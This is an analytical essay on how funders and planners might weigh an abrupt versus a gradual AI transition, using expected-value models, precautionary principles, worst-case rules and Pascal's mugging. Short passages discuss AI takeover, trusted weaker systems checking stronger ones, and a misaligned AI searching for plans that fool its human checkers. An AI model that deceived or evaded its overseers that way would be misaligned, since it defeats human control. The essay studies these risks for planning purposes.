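Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned the argument into a formula. He applied it to AI that arrives soon and AI that arrives later, but it works equally well for abrupt and gradual transitions. With a term added for stakes, which he could leave out because both of his scenarios involved the same kind of catastrophe, it is:

value of one more unit of effort = probability × stakes × tractability ÷ total work

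Stakes are how much better success would be than failure in that scenario. Tractability is how much a given percentage increase in work raises the chance of success. Total work includes everything anyone will do on the problem before they need the solution.

Dividing by total work follows from assuming logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of effort adds the same amount to the chance of success. This assumption makes sense when nobody knows how hard a problem is. Suppose making AI safe could take anywhere from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years, and the amount needed is equally likely to be between 10 and 100, between 100 and 1,000, or between 1,000 and 10,000. Going from 10 to 100 researcher-years then has a one-in-three chance of solving the problem, and so does going from 1,000 to 10,000, which takes 100 times as much work.

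In an invented example, an abrupt transition has a 10% probability, and other people will do 50 units of work on it. The gradual scenario has a 90% probability, and others will do 1,000 units. The stakes and tractability are the same in both, and a funder has 100 units to allocate.

The first unit is worth 0.1 ÷ 50 = 0.002 in the abrupt scenario and 0.9 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0009 in the gradual one, so it should go to the abrupt scenario. Each further unit there is worth a little less. The funder should divide the units so that one more would do equal good in either scenario, which means 65 for the abrupt scenario and 35 for the gradual one.

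A shortcut gives the same answer. If stakes and tractability are equal, logarithmic returns imply that each scenario's share of all the work should match its probability. The total is 1,150 units, including the funder's 100, so the 10% scenario should get 115. Others already provide 50 of those, so the funder should provide 65.

If the probability of an abrupt transition were below 4.3%, others would already be doing more than its share of the work, and the funder should give it nothing. (For someone with only one unit to place, the cut-off is 4.8%.) Above 13%, it should get all 100 units. The recommendation is also sensitive to the other assumptions:

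| Change to the example | Units for the abrupt scenario at 10% | It gets none below | It gets everything above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 65 | 4.3% | 13% |
| Work on the gradual scenario is twice as tractable | 11 | 8.3% | 23% |
| Others do 100 units of work on the abrupt scenario, not 50 | 20 | 8.3% | 17% |
| The gradual scenario has 50% more at stake | 29 | 6.4% | 18% |

In the original example, raising the probability from 5% to 15% increases the funder's allocation to the abrupt scenario from about 8 units to all 100. The change is this large because the funder controls less than a tenth of the total and is filling a gap that others have left. Someone who controlled all 1,150 units would put 115 into the abrupt scenario and 1,035 into the gradual one. At those odds, no reasonable reading of the formula implies that the whole field should drop the gradual scenario.

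Funders can also overshoot if they don't take account of one another. Suppose ten funders have 100 units each. If each assumes that nobody else will respond to the gap, together they will put 650 units into the abrupt scenario. But the total is now 2,050 units, so the abrupt scenario should get 205, and the ten funders together should add only 155. Baumann argues more generally that people working towards the same goal should coordinate and consider what the whole group needs next.

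### How far to trust logarithmic returns

Cotton-Barratt warned that his models depended quite a bit on the assumption of logarithmic returns. In a separate post on research funding, he gives some evidence for it: the number of newly approved drugs in the United States has risen roughly linearly while spending has grown exponentially, as logarithmic returns predict. But he expects the pattern to fail at the start and end of a field's life. In data he cites, the number of leading contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, and with the square root of that total in young ones. He wasn't sure that this count was a good measure of progress.

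AI safety is arguably still a young field, and square-root returns would change the answer. With logarithmic returns, a unit added to 50 is worth 20 times as much as a unit added to 1,000. With square-root returns, it is worth only about 4.5 times as much, too little to offset odds of nine to one against. In the invented example, the abrupt scenario would get nothing at a probability of 10%. It would need about 18% to get its first unit and about 28% to get everything.

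Small amounts of work might also achieve nothing. The Global Priorities Project describes a task with one part of unknown difficulty and another, repetitive part known to take 1,000 units of work, so nobody can finish it until the total passes 1,000. If preparing for an abrupt transition is similar, with a known minimum of 200 units, a funder who adds 100 units to the existing 50 achieves nothing. The fact that few others are working on the problem is then a reason not to fund it, unless the funder can persuade others to join.

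A reader of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's essay asked whether the argument depends on how hopeful one is about each scenario. If an abrupt transition is almost certain to end badly whatever anyone does, extra work on it is wasted. Someone replied that any adjustment for this should be modest, because none of the arguments about how hard the problem is are very robust. That seems right for someone unsure how hard the problem is. People who are confident that an abrupt transition would be hopeless should put more effort into making one less likely.

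### Filling in real numbers

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the institute to estimate the quantities in his formula. He defined "soon" as within the next 20 years and "later" as the 50 years after that. The median estimate was that AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive soon as later. The estimators also thought that a unit of early work would be about 1.5 times as relevant if AI came soon, since it is easier to see what will be useful in the near future. They expected the problem to receive ten times as much work in total if AI came later. Multiplying 0.22 by 1.5 and 10 gives 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on the soon scenario was about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one, despite being less likely to be needed.

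The individual guesses varied widely. Combining the lowest answer to each question gives a ratio of about 0.12, while combining the highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the conclusion. He concluded only that neither scenario was thousands of times more valuable to work on than the other, so a very good opportunity in one would often beat a typical opportunity in the other.

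This calculation also assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt therefore built a second model in which work attracts more work, so adding 1% to everything done so far keeps the total 1% higher as the field grows. The eventual size of the field then no longer counts against early work on the later scenario, and only the amount of work already done matters. The estimators thought the later problem had received three times as much work as the sooner one, and 0.22 times 3 is 0.66. In this model, work on the later scenario is about one and a half times as valuable as work on the sooner one.

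The same change would reverse the result of the invented example. Suppose the 1,000 units of work on the gradual scenario will grow out of 100 units that exist today. One unit added now would become ten, and its value would rise from 0.0009 to 0.009. An abrupt transition would leave no time for that growth, so a unit of work on that scenario would still be worth 0.002, less than a quarter as much.

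Cotton-Barratt made both models extreme on purpose and expected the truth to be somewhere between them. Which one is closer depends on the kind of work. A technical result that researchers need during an abrupt transition may do all its good directly. Training researchers or building a new organisation does much of its good through later work, and an abrupt transition could come before much of that work is done.

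### Can early work hit the target?

Early researchers may also prepare for the wrong danger. In an essay on when to do this kind of work, Ord calls this nearsightedness. Someone could spend a decade making one kind of AI safer, only to learn that the danger came from something else, that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that later tools made the work easy. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done early was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. Work on growing the effort, or on finding a better direction for it, could plausibly be worth ten times as much early on.

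Ord was thinking about risks 25 to 35 years away. If the decisive period is only a year or two off, as some forecasters now believe, researchers can see it much more clearly, and there is much less time for anything to grow. Ord later added a note accepting Cotton-Barratt's argument that some specific research should begin early as a hedge.

Nearsightedness about future AI has different implications for early arrival and fast takeoff. If AI arrives soon, it will probably resemble the AI that researchers can study now, which is why Cotton-Barratt's colleagues thought early work would be more relevant in that case. But if AI goes from familiar to far beyond human ability in a few months, the systems that matter most could be very unlike anything researchers could study beforehand, even if the process starts tomorrow. Baumann suggests that safety techniques might stop working once AI passes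 some level of ability. In a gradual transition, researchers would have a chance to notice this and try something else.

In the invented example, the first unit of work is worth about 2.2 times as much in the abrupt scenario as in the gradual one. That advantage disappears if work done today is less than about 45% as likely to be useful in an abrupt transition as in a gradual one. Nobody knows the real figure. A tenfold penalty of the size Ord mentions would be enough to remove the advantage, but he was comparing early and late work, and in an abrupt transition there may be no chance to do the work late. The penalty should be smaller for work that does not depend on the details of future AI, such as building up money, political influence and supporters, which Ord notes can go to whatever turns out to matter.

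Another advantage of gradual scenarios is that AI itself may be able to help. If human-level systems are available for several years and people can control them, a funder could pay to run them on safety research. This raises the value of money in a gradual transition, but it can lower the value of research done today. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of drug discovery. If AI is about to make it dramatically faster, searching for drugs without it now helps only until the AI arrives, after which the new results far outweigh the old ones. The same could happen to today's safety research if AI systems can redo it in a week.

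*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that in many cases people should start preparing now, though it takes seriously the sceptical view that they should work only on alignment and leave everything else to an aligned superintelligence. AI cannot help with decisions that people have to make before it is available or before they can trust it. An abrupt transition probably involves more of these decisions, because it leaves less time between getting AIs that can do useful research and having to act on what they find. On balance, the prospect of AI labour seems to be a reason to save money if the transition will be gradual and to do research now if it will be abrupt.

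### Forethought's estimates

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, challenges the common claim that people should focus on the earliest plausible dates for powerful AI because those scenarios are neglected and dangerous. The note compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027 (short timelines), 2035 (medium) and 2045 (long). It considers only how much good people could do in each scenario, leaving aside how likely each one is.

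Taylor and MacAskill point out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the world would otherwise go well. They therefore multiply the reduction in takeover risk by the value of the future without a takeover. That value is the stakes term in the formula, which was assumed to be equal in both scenarios in the invented example.

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated this value by guessing the chances of avoiding several things that could spoil the future even if humans stayed in control, then multiplying the guesses. In the table, Taylor's figure comes first and MacAskill's second. Each guess assumes that the rows above it have gone well.

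| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of the world by fewer than 20 people | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57%, 16.0% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures in how people reflect on and combine their values | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
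| Resulting value of the future, where 1 is the best achievable | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

Taylor's estimate of the future's value is 29% higher for a 2035 timeline than for a 2027 one, and MacAskill's is 54% higher. Forethought rounds this range to 30–50%. Their estimates are also 55–90% higher for medium timelines than for long ones. The 90% figure looks too high, because Taylor's four guesses for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not the printed 0.14. With 0.16, her estimate would be about 75% higher for medium timelines than for long ones.

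Forethought says the future is worth less on short timelines mainly because of extreme concentration of power. In the table, however, the row for power held by fewer than 20 people raises the 2035 value by only 5% in Taylor's estimates and 8% in MacAskill's. Most of the difference comes from the two rows about values and reflection. Power held by 100 people instead of 20 would count in the values row, so the explanation may still be partly right. But the estimates in these two rows also have the least support. Taylor calls her numbers there "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure about the reflection row.

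They acknowledge that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put short timelines ahead. Their two estimates for 2027 also differ by a factor of five, mostly because they disagree about how many people have good enough values. The 30–50% figure is therefore best treated as an illustration that stakes can differ between scenarios, but it doesn't establish which has more at stake.

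If the figure is right, someone trying to prevent an AI takeover has more leverage on short timelines only if they can reduce the risk by 30–50% more than they could on medium timelines. For example, someone who could reduce it by one percentage point on medium timelines would need to reduce it by 1.3 to 1.5 points on short ones. Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably meet this condition, because capable people will be the scarce resource on short timelines.

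They think funders should instead aim at dates closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well without time to set up organisations or train researchers. For work on improving a future without a takeover, they tentatively favour long timelines, where they expect a takeover to be less likely.

A funder aiming at 2035 can still have good reasons to spend more this year, particularly on people and organisations that need years to develop. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled how quickly funders should spend and tentatively concluded that they should use at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. At the time, the community was spending at most 3%.

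### Arrival dates and takeoff speeds

Forethought's figures compare dates, so they don't directly measure the leverage of preparing for an abrupt transition. The two are related, because Taylor and MacAskill expect takeoff to be slower if AI arrives later. They think the fastest feedback loop, in which AI improves software, is likely to be automated before the slower ones that involve designing and manufacturing chips. And if each improvement in AI is hard to achieve, takeoff will start later and move more slowly.

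Some of their reasoning is about speed, and it carries over well. A slower takeoff gives institutions more warning and people longer to use AI that they can still control. Many plans for preventing a takeover use weaker, trusted systems to check stronger ones, which works less well if the stronger ones improve too quickly. A very fast takeoff also makes it easier for one company or government to get far enough ahead to dominate everyone else. This suggests that preventing a takeover might be worth somewhat less in an abrupt transition, because more could still go wrong afterwards.

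Other parts of the estimate depend on when the transition begins, regardless of how abrupt it is. If it began in 2035, society would have had eight more years of scientific progress, and the safety community eight more years to grow. China would have had longer to catch up with the United States, which is one of the main reasons Taylor and MacAskill rate long timelines lower. There would also have been more years in which a war or a pandemic could happen first.

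Using 30–50% as the extra value of a gradual transition would therefore be a mistake, but its effect on the invented example would be moderate. The abrupt scenario's allocation would fall from 65 units to between 29 and 41, and it would get nothing only if its probability were below about 6%. Doubling the tractability of work on the gradual scenario has a larger effect, as does switching to square-root returns.

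The split between researchers and funders also needs some adjustment. Experienced researchers have the most leverage when there is no time to train anyone else. That is true if powerful AI arrives next year, but only partly true of an abrupt transition in 2035, because funders could train people in the meantime. They could not count on having several years after human-level AI arrives to fund safety research done by that AI. They would therefore need to have trained people, tested methods and working organisations in place before the transition starts.

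## Should it be guarded against whatever its probability?

The funder's calculations all needed a probability for the abrupt transition. People who can't agree on a figure may prefer a rule that doesn't use one. Lawyers and philosophers have developed several such rules, mostly for environmental dangers, known collectively as the precautionary principle. They call for action against a serious threat before anyone has established how likely it is.

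### Acting before the evidence is in

Much of the support for precaution comes from past mistakes. Regulators often disregarded the dangers of substances such as asbestos because nobody had proved a link to disease, and the proof often came too late to prevent severe damage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes two well-known responses. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The scientists, lawyers and policymakers who met at Wingspread in 1998 went further, holding that society should take precautions against such threats and that whoever proposes a risky activity should bear the burden of proof.

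An abrupt AI transition fits this reasoning well. It would by definition happen too fast for institutions to respond, and conclusive evidence might come only with the transition. It could also cause irreversible losses, such as humans permanently losing control of advanced AI.

One of the two possible mistakes is also much worse than the other. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon illustrates this for climate change with two scenarios. In "Unnecessary Expenditure", people pay for precautions that turn out to be pointless. In "Methane Nightmare", they take no precautions and the Earth becomes barely habitable. If an unneeded hedge against an abrupt AI transition wastes some money, and failing to hedge could destroy humanity's future, a planner arguably doesn't need exact odds to see which mistake to avoid.

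The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is better known as a critic of precaution, but *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) defends it for catastrophes only. The paper gives three grounds: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss, politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits come much later, and sometimes nobody can assign probabilities at all. Only the third is a reason to decide by something other than expected value, because someone who calculated expected value correctly and acted on it promptly would already avoid the first two problems.

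### Choosing by the worst case

The usual candidate for such a decision is maximin, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, without using probabilities. Minimax regret, a rival rule, also uses no probabilities. It measures how far each outcome falls short of the best achievable in the same scenario, then chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

In this invented example, a planner has to choose between a heavy hedge and a plan for the mainline forecast, which is the gradual scenario:

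| | Gradual scenario | Abrupt transition | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy hedge | 60 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Plan for the mainline | 100 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

A planner using maximin would hedge, because the worst outcome is 20 with the hedge and 0 without it. A planner using minimax regret would keep the mainline plan, because hedging unnecessarily would lose 40, while failing to hedge when it was needed would lose only 20. A planner maximizing expected value would hedge only if the abrupt transition were more than two-thirds likely, since hedging loses 40 in one scenario and gains 20 in the other.

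So the two rules that ignore probability recommend opposite plans. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits lost through precaution. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects the search for a single rule and argues that a handful of practices from navigation better match people's intuitions about precaution.

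One of Hansson's own examples shows a further problem with maximin. A lake is dying, and adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary, or might fail. The chemical also harms animals that drink the water. The worst possible outcome is a dead lake and harmed animals, so maximin recommends leaving the lake alone. Hansson accepts this as the cautious choice.

The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose there is also a chance that an abrupt transition ends badly regardless of preparation. In that case, the mainline plan would still yield 0, and the heavy hedge would yield, say, −10, because the planner spent resources on preparations that didn't help. Under maximin, the planner would now choose the mainline plan, even if the hopeless case had a one-in-a-million chance. Nobody can guarantee that a hedge against an abrupt transition will work, so a planner who applies maximin strictly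 could take no precautions at all.

Most defenders of maximin therefore restrict it. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner's 2006 paper *A Core Precautionary Principle* adapts conditions from John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them, the rule applies when:

1. knowledge of the probabilities is impossible or at best extremely insecure;
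2. the decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
3. the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
4. the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner thinks buying insurance meets these conditions, and that the dispute over climate change is about whether they hold. His earlier article *Ethics and Global Climate Change* (2004) illustrates the condition of caring little about the gains with a calculation by the economist Thomas Schelling, who found that permanently losing 2% of output would only delay a doubling of American incomes from 2060 to 2062.

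An abrupt AI transition clearly meets the conditions about realistic and unacceptable outcomes. Its probability is insecure, though perhaps not "extremely" so, since there are measurements and a usable range. The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. A light hedge might sacrifice as little as Schelling's two years. A heavy one could take researchers and political attention away from the gradual scenario, where humans could also lose control of AI. The planner would then be giving up protection against another catastrophe, which is hard to care little about.

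*The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) objects to applying Rawls's argument to real policy at all. Rawls imagined a single chooser with two well-defined options, one of which had an acceptable worst case. Climate policy has many decision-makers, and nobody knows in enough detail how to build a global energy system without carbon emissions. A country that acts alone may drive polluting industries elsewhere. AI policy has the same difficulties, since a company that slows down may lose its lead to a less careful one.

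The rules agree when the stakes are unequal enough. If the mainline plan yielded −1,000 in an abrupt transition instead of 0, maximin and minimax regret would both favour the hedge, as would expected value if the probability of an abrupt transition were above about 4%. The philosopher Greg Bognar uses this kind of agreement to argue that Gardiner's principle is redundant. He claims that when the principle's conditions hold, a planner can treat the scenarios as equally likely, maximise expected value and get the same answer. In the changed example, the expected values would be 40 for the hedge and −450 for the mainline plan. Critics reply that assuming equal odds creates an illusion of control, because not knowing the odds is different from knowing that they are even. But Bognar's argument makes it harder to claim that the principle adds much in the cases where it is most convincing.

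A cautious planner can also keep using the probabilities but give worse outcomes more weight. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends this approach for climate policy in *Weighing the risks of climate change*, as an alternative to the precautionary principle that still takes account of the cost of precautions. In a simple version, the planner squares the probability of the better outcome, so a 70% chance counts as 49%. In the original table, that lowers the probability at which the hedge becomes worthwhile from 67% to about 42%. This caution can change the decision, but the decision still depends on the forecast.

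### Can the expected loss be infinite?

The economist Martin Weitzman started from ordinary expected-value reasoning and reached a conclusion that looks like extreme precaution. He argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that uncertainty about how the world works can make extreme outcomes dominate the calculation.

His argument depends on how much an extra unit of consumption is worth to people who have little. Economists often assume this value is proportional to C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra unit becomes four times as valuable each time consumption halves.

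In a hypothetical series of disasters, each leaves society with half the resources left by the one before, and an extra unit of resources is worth four times as much as it was after the previous disaster. Each disaster contributes its probability times that value to the unit's expected value. If each disaster is a tenth as likely as the one before, each contribution is 40% of the previous one, and the total is finite. If each is a third as likely, each contribution is a third larger than the previous one, and the total has no limit.

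The outcome therefore depends on how quickly the probabilities fall. If the number of halvings followed a bell curve and everyone knew its spread, the tail would be thin enough to keep the total finite. But people have to estimate the spread from limited data, and it might be much wider than the data suggest. Averaging over all the spreads that remain possible produces a curve with a fat tail. Far enough out, each further halving is almost as likely as the one before, while the value of an extra unit keeps quadrupling. From some point on, the contributions grow without end. More data pushes that point further out, but no finite amount removes it.

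This is the "dismal theorem". Taken literally, it implies that society should give up almost everything it has to pass one more guaranteed unit of consumption to the future. Weitzman didn't recommend this. Capping how bad things can get makes the total finite again, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap, and there is almost no evidence about where to set it.

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), the economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem needs both fat tails and strong risk aversion. The total is finite, and ordinary analysis works, if the tail is thin enough or if the value of extra consumption stops rising once people are poor enough. He concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which are not met in a wide range of uncertain situations. He also granted that Weitzman had made an important point about how analysts choose their probability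 distributions.

Nordhaus's reply seems right for the choice between hedging and planning for the mainline. That example has two scenarios with finite payoffs, so there is no endless series to add up. Treating human extinction as infinitely bad would make the total infinite, but then any action that changes the chance of extinction at all would also have infinite value. Work on AI, pandemics and asteroids would all have equal value, so the calculation could not help anyone divide a budget among them.

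Weitzman's point about distributions is more useful for AI. Davidson and Houlden's model assumes that the initial speed-up can't exceed 32 times. This makes little difference to the probability of three years of progress in one, but it could matter a great deal for estimates of the most extreme transitions, because it rules some of them out in advance. Planners therefore have reason to examine the ends of a forecaster's range as carefully as the median. They still can't ignore probability, since the theorem itself is about how fast probabilities fall.

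### Why engineers assume the worst

AI safety researchers also tend to plan for the worst, but often for reasons unrelated to maximin. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris (2021) distinguishes several reasons that he thinks researchers often confuse.

One argument for guarding against a danger whatever its probability applies when there is an adversary. Suppose ten smart people check a misaligned AI's plans for hidden dangers. Only a tiny fraction of possible plans might be both disastrous and able to fool them, but the AI is looking for those plans, so their rarity is little comfort.

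Training an AI is different because it doesn't search for the worst possible system. It might produce a misaligned system because most of the systems it could find are misaligned, but if half were safe, there would be a 50% chance of getting a safe one. Takeoff speed is more like AI training, because nobody is searching for the most abrupt transition possible. Companies are trying to automate research quickly, which is a reason to raise the probability of a fast takeoff, but the probability still matters.

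Shlegeris thinks a fast takeoff is less likely than Yudkowsky does, but fundamentally agrees with him about adversaries. Someone can therefore assume the worst about what a misaligned AI would do without assuming that it will arrive suddenly.

Researchers may also want a solution that works as widely as possible. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. They know this is usually false, but a method that keeps messages private under that assumption also works when nobody is listening. A comment on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* adds that the worst case is often much easier to reason about than a realistic one.

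The closest thing to a good reason for setting probability aside is that the same safety technique could work in both an abrupt and a gradual transition. It would have to be one that doesn't rely on years of experience with weaker systems. Researchers could develop it without agreeing on which transition to expect, as long as it doesn't require many more resources than a technique that only works in a gradual one, and as long as the pessimistic assumption of an abrupt transition doesn't make the problem impossible to solve.

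Another reason is that work does more good in some situations than in others. Shlegeris imagines that the chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve as safety research progresses. A little progress then adds about 25 times as much to that chance when it is 50% as when it is 1% or 99%. On this model, people who think disaster is unlikely should concentrate on situations that are worse than they expect, and people who think it is likely should concentrate on better ones. This is a version of the argument from leverage, and like any expected-value argument, it depends on probabilities.

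Finally, many unlikely problems can add up. Shlegeris gives the example of a terrorist joining the team that labels an AI's training data and corrupting the data. He doesn't think this is very likely, but guesses that there are about 100 similarly plausible ways for things to go wrong. If each had an independent 1% chance, there would be about a 63% chance of at least one happening. It can be worth having someone work through such a list even if no single item would justify much concern.

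Mary Phuong, who commented on a draft, suggested separating the question of when to believe things will go badly from that of when to work on situations where they do.

### When the precaution is dangerous

The most common objection to precautionary rules is that precautions can cause catastrophes too. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argues that the strong form of the principle is "literally paralyzing", because it forbids any step that might create a risk, and every step, including doing nothing, creates some risk.

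In 2002, the philosopher Neil Manson made a related objection to what he called the catastrophe principle, which holds that the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to require a remedy. With enough imagination, one can describe a way for the remedy to cause a catastrophe too, and the principle then forbids the remedy. Manson's objection resembles a standard reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that the possibility of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God, and critics answered that other possible gods might reward disbelief instead.

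Hedging against an abrupt transition has plausible dangers. Warnings could backfire, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord worry, emergency powers over AI could help a small group take control of a country, and slowing AI down could delay medicines that would save many lives. Sunstein's more recent *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* discusses decisions without known probabilities and mentions AI as a possible case. He warns that eliminating the worst case, though tempting, can impose high costs and risks, rule out possible "miracles", or create new risks of unknown size.

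Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein criticizes a principle hardly anyone holds. Most versions apply only to serious threats, and the dangers of acting and not acting are often far from equal. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds a consistency test, under which a version of the principle must not also advise against the precaution it recommends. Planners should then choose the least burdensome precaution that passes. Under this test, a merely imagined threat can't justify any precaution, because an equally imaginary threat would count against taking it. If planners demand better evidence, some precautions will pass. Research on controlling fast-improving AI probably would, but putting all AI development under one government might not, since that could credibly end in catastrophe too.

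Steel also reviewed cases that critics had cited as excessive precaution. In many, regulators had never imposed a rule. Where they had, the measures were mostly limited and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. He concluded that harmful delay is a more systematic error than excessive precaution. This is decent evidence against dismissing precaution as hysteria, but major precautions against an abrupt AI transition would be far more burdensome than a warning label.

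The problem of competing disasters is harder to answer. Gardiner's condition that outcomes be realistic removes the fanciful ones, and Carter and Peterson discuss a minimum probability below which precaution does not apply. The philosopher David Resnik would judge plausibility by criteria such as precedent, analogy and consistency with existing knowledge. An abrupt transition passes such a test, because researchers can describe the feedback loop that would cause it and METR has measured some acceleration. But nuclear war, engineered pandemics and a gradual loss of control over AI also pass. If probability then stops mattering, a funder has to treat a 40% danger and a 1% danger of the same size alike, which nobody with a limited budget should accept.

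### Two meanings of "whatever its probability"

Some people want to guard against an abrupt transition whatever its probability. They could mean that the probability is irrelevant, or that the right decision is the same for every probability a reasonable person might hold. The second claim is much easier to defend.

A major AI discontinuity should be guarded against whatever its probability only if the loss would be so bad that no amount of ordinary benefit could outweigh even a small chance of it. The hedge would also have to work reliably and create no comparable danger, and no other catastrophe could have an equal claim on the same resources. Some people accept the first condition for human extinction. None of the other conditions holds for any heavy hedge that a government or funder could adopt today. Very small probabilities raise further problems, which philosophers discuss as fanaticism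 and Pascal's mugging.

The modest claim needs only a credible range and some arithmetic. Field, Yohe and colleagues (2012) recommend this general approach for climate policy, where people disagree about the probabilities and how much risk to accept. They call it robust decision-making, which involves examining a policy over a range of possible outcomes.

Let G be what a hedge gains if the transition is abrupt, and C what it loses if the transition is gradual. At probability *p* of an abrupt transition, hedging has a higher expected value than not hedging if G ÷ C is greater than (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*, the odds against an abrupt transition. Those odds fall from 19:1 to 1:1 as *p* rises from 5% to 50%, the range suggested earlier for fast acceleration. A hedge is therefore worthwhile across the whole range if G is more than 19 times C, and nowhere in the range if G is less than C. For anything in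 between, the planner needs a more precise estimate of the probability.

Some invented options, each compared with the mainline plan that yields 100 and 0, show how much this depends on the hedge:

| Option | Cost if gradual | Gain if abrupt | Gain ÷ cost | Best choice between 5% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy hedge, yielding 60 and 20 | 40 | 20 | 0.5 | Mainline plan throughout |
| Medium hedge, yielding 90 and 40 | 10 | 40 | 4 | Hedge only above 20% |
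| Light hedge, yielding 99 and 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 | Hedge throughout |
| Heavy hedge, if the mainline plan would yield −1,000 in an abrupt transition | 40 | 1,020 | 25.5 | Hedge throughout |

The argument works for hedges that require very little or prevent an enormous loss, but it still depends on an estimate of how well the hedge would work. If the light hedge had only a 50% chance of working, its expected gain would fall to 10, and it would be worthwhile only if the probability of an abrupt transition were above about 9%. Any danger the hedge creates also reduces the ratio. Someone who puts the probability of an abrupt transition at 1% faces odds of 99 to 1 against it and would reject every option in the table.

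Passing this test also shows only that the hedge is better than no hedge. In the earlier example, the right share of the funder's 100 units changed sharply between probabilities of 5% and 15%. People who disagree about the odds can therefore agree to start a cheap hedge, but they still need a forecast to decide how large it should become.

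## Can a probability be too small to act on?

If the stakes are fixed, each hedge in that table stops being worthwhile once an abrupt transition is unlikely enough. But someone who counts everyone who might ever live can make the stakes so large that acting on a one-in-a-trillion chance has the higher expected value. Some people suspect that the whole case for worrying about AI relies on this reasoning, and that the same arithmetic could justify almost anything.

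### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless he gets five dollars. In this notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with 7.6 trillion levels, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

He is almost certainly lying, but it is hard to be sure enough of that to ignore the threat. One formal version of Occam's razor halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. A hypothesis that needs 100 more bits is about 10^30 times less likely. But writing 3^^^^3 takes only a few symbols, so the threat can grow enormously without its description getting much longer. Multiplying the tiny probability by the number of victims gives an expected loss far greater than five dollars.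 Yudkowsky had no satisfactory resolution.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents this problem as a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, which contains ten livres, and promises to bring back ten times as much tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance of getting the 100 livres at perhaps one in a thousand, so the offer is worth a tenth of a livre to him. The mugger then claims to have magic powers and promises him a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life. If Pascal gives that even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance, his expected gain is 1,000 happy days. Because he is committed to maximising expected value, he hands over the wallet. He can't object that infinities break the calculation, because the mugger insists that his powers are finite.

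The philosopher Peter Baumann (2009) replied in *Counting on numbers* that Pascal should trust the mugger less as the promised sum grows. This works only if doubling the promise at least halves its credibility, and the argument about program length is a reason to doubt that it would. Robin Hanson proposed a "leverage penalty" that would reduce credibility fast enough by dividing the probability of any claim to control the fate of N people by roughly N. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that this could penalise claims that are probable enough to take seriously. Under the penalty, a scientist who had found a way to protect everyone alive would start with odds of about eight billion to one against being right.

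### Trading with the devil

The problem doesn't depend on anyone lying. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, which seems well worth the risk. He then offers more trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the ticket promises 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and the person dies that night.

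Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, so someone who maximises expected years accepts them all. A simple version of the cautious rule from Buchak's work squares the probabilities, but this barely helps, because each trade still multiplies the result by 9.98.

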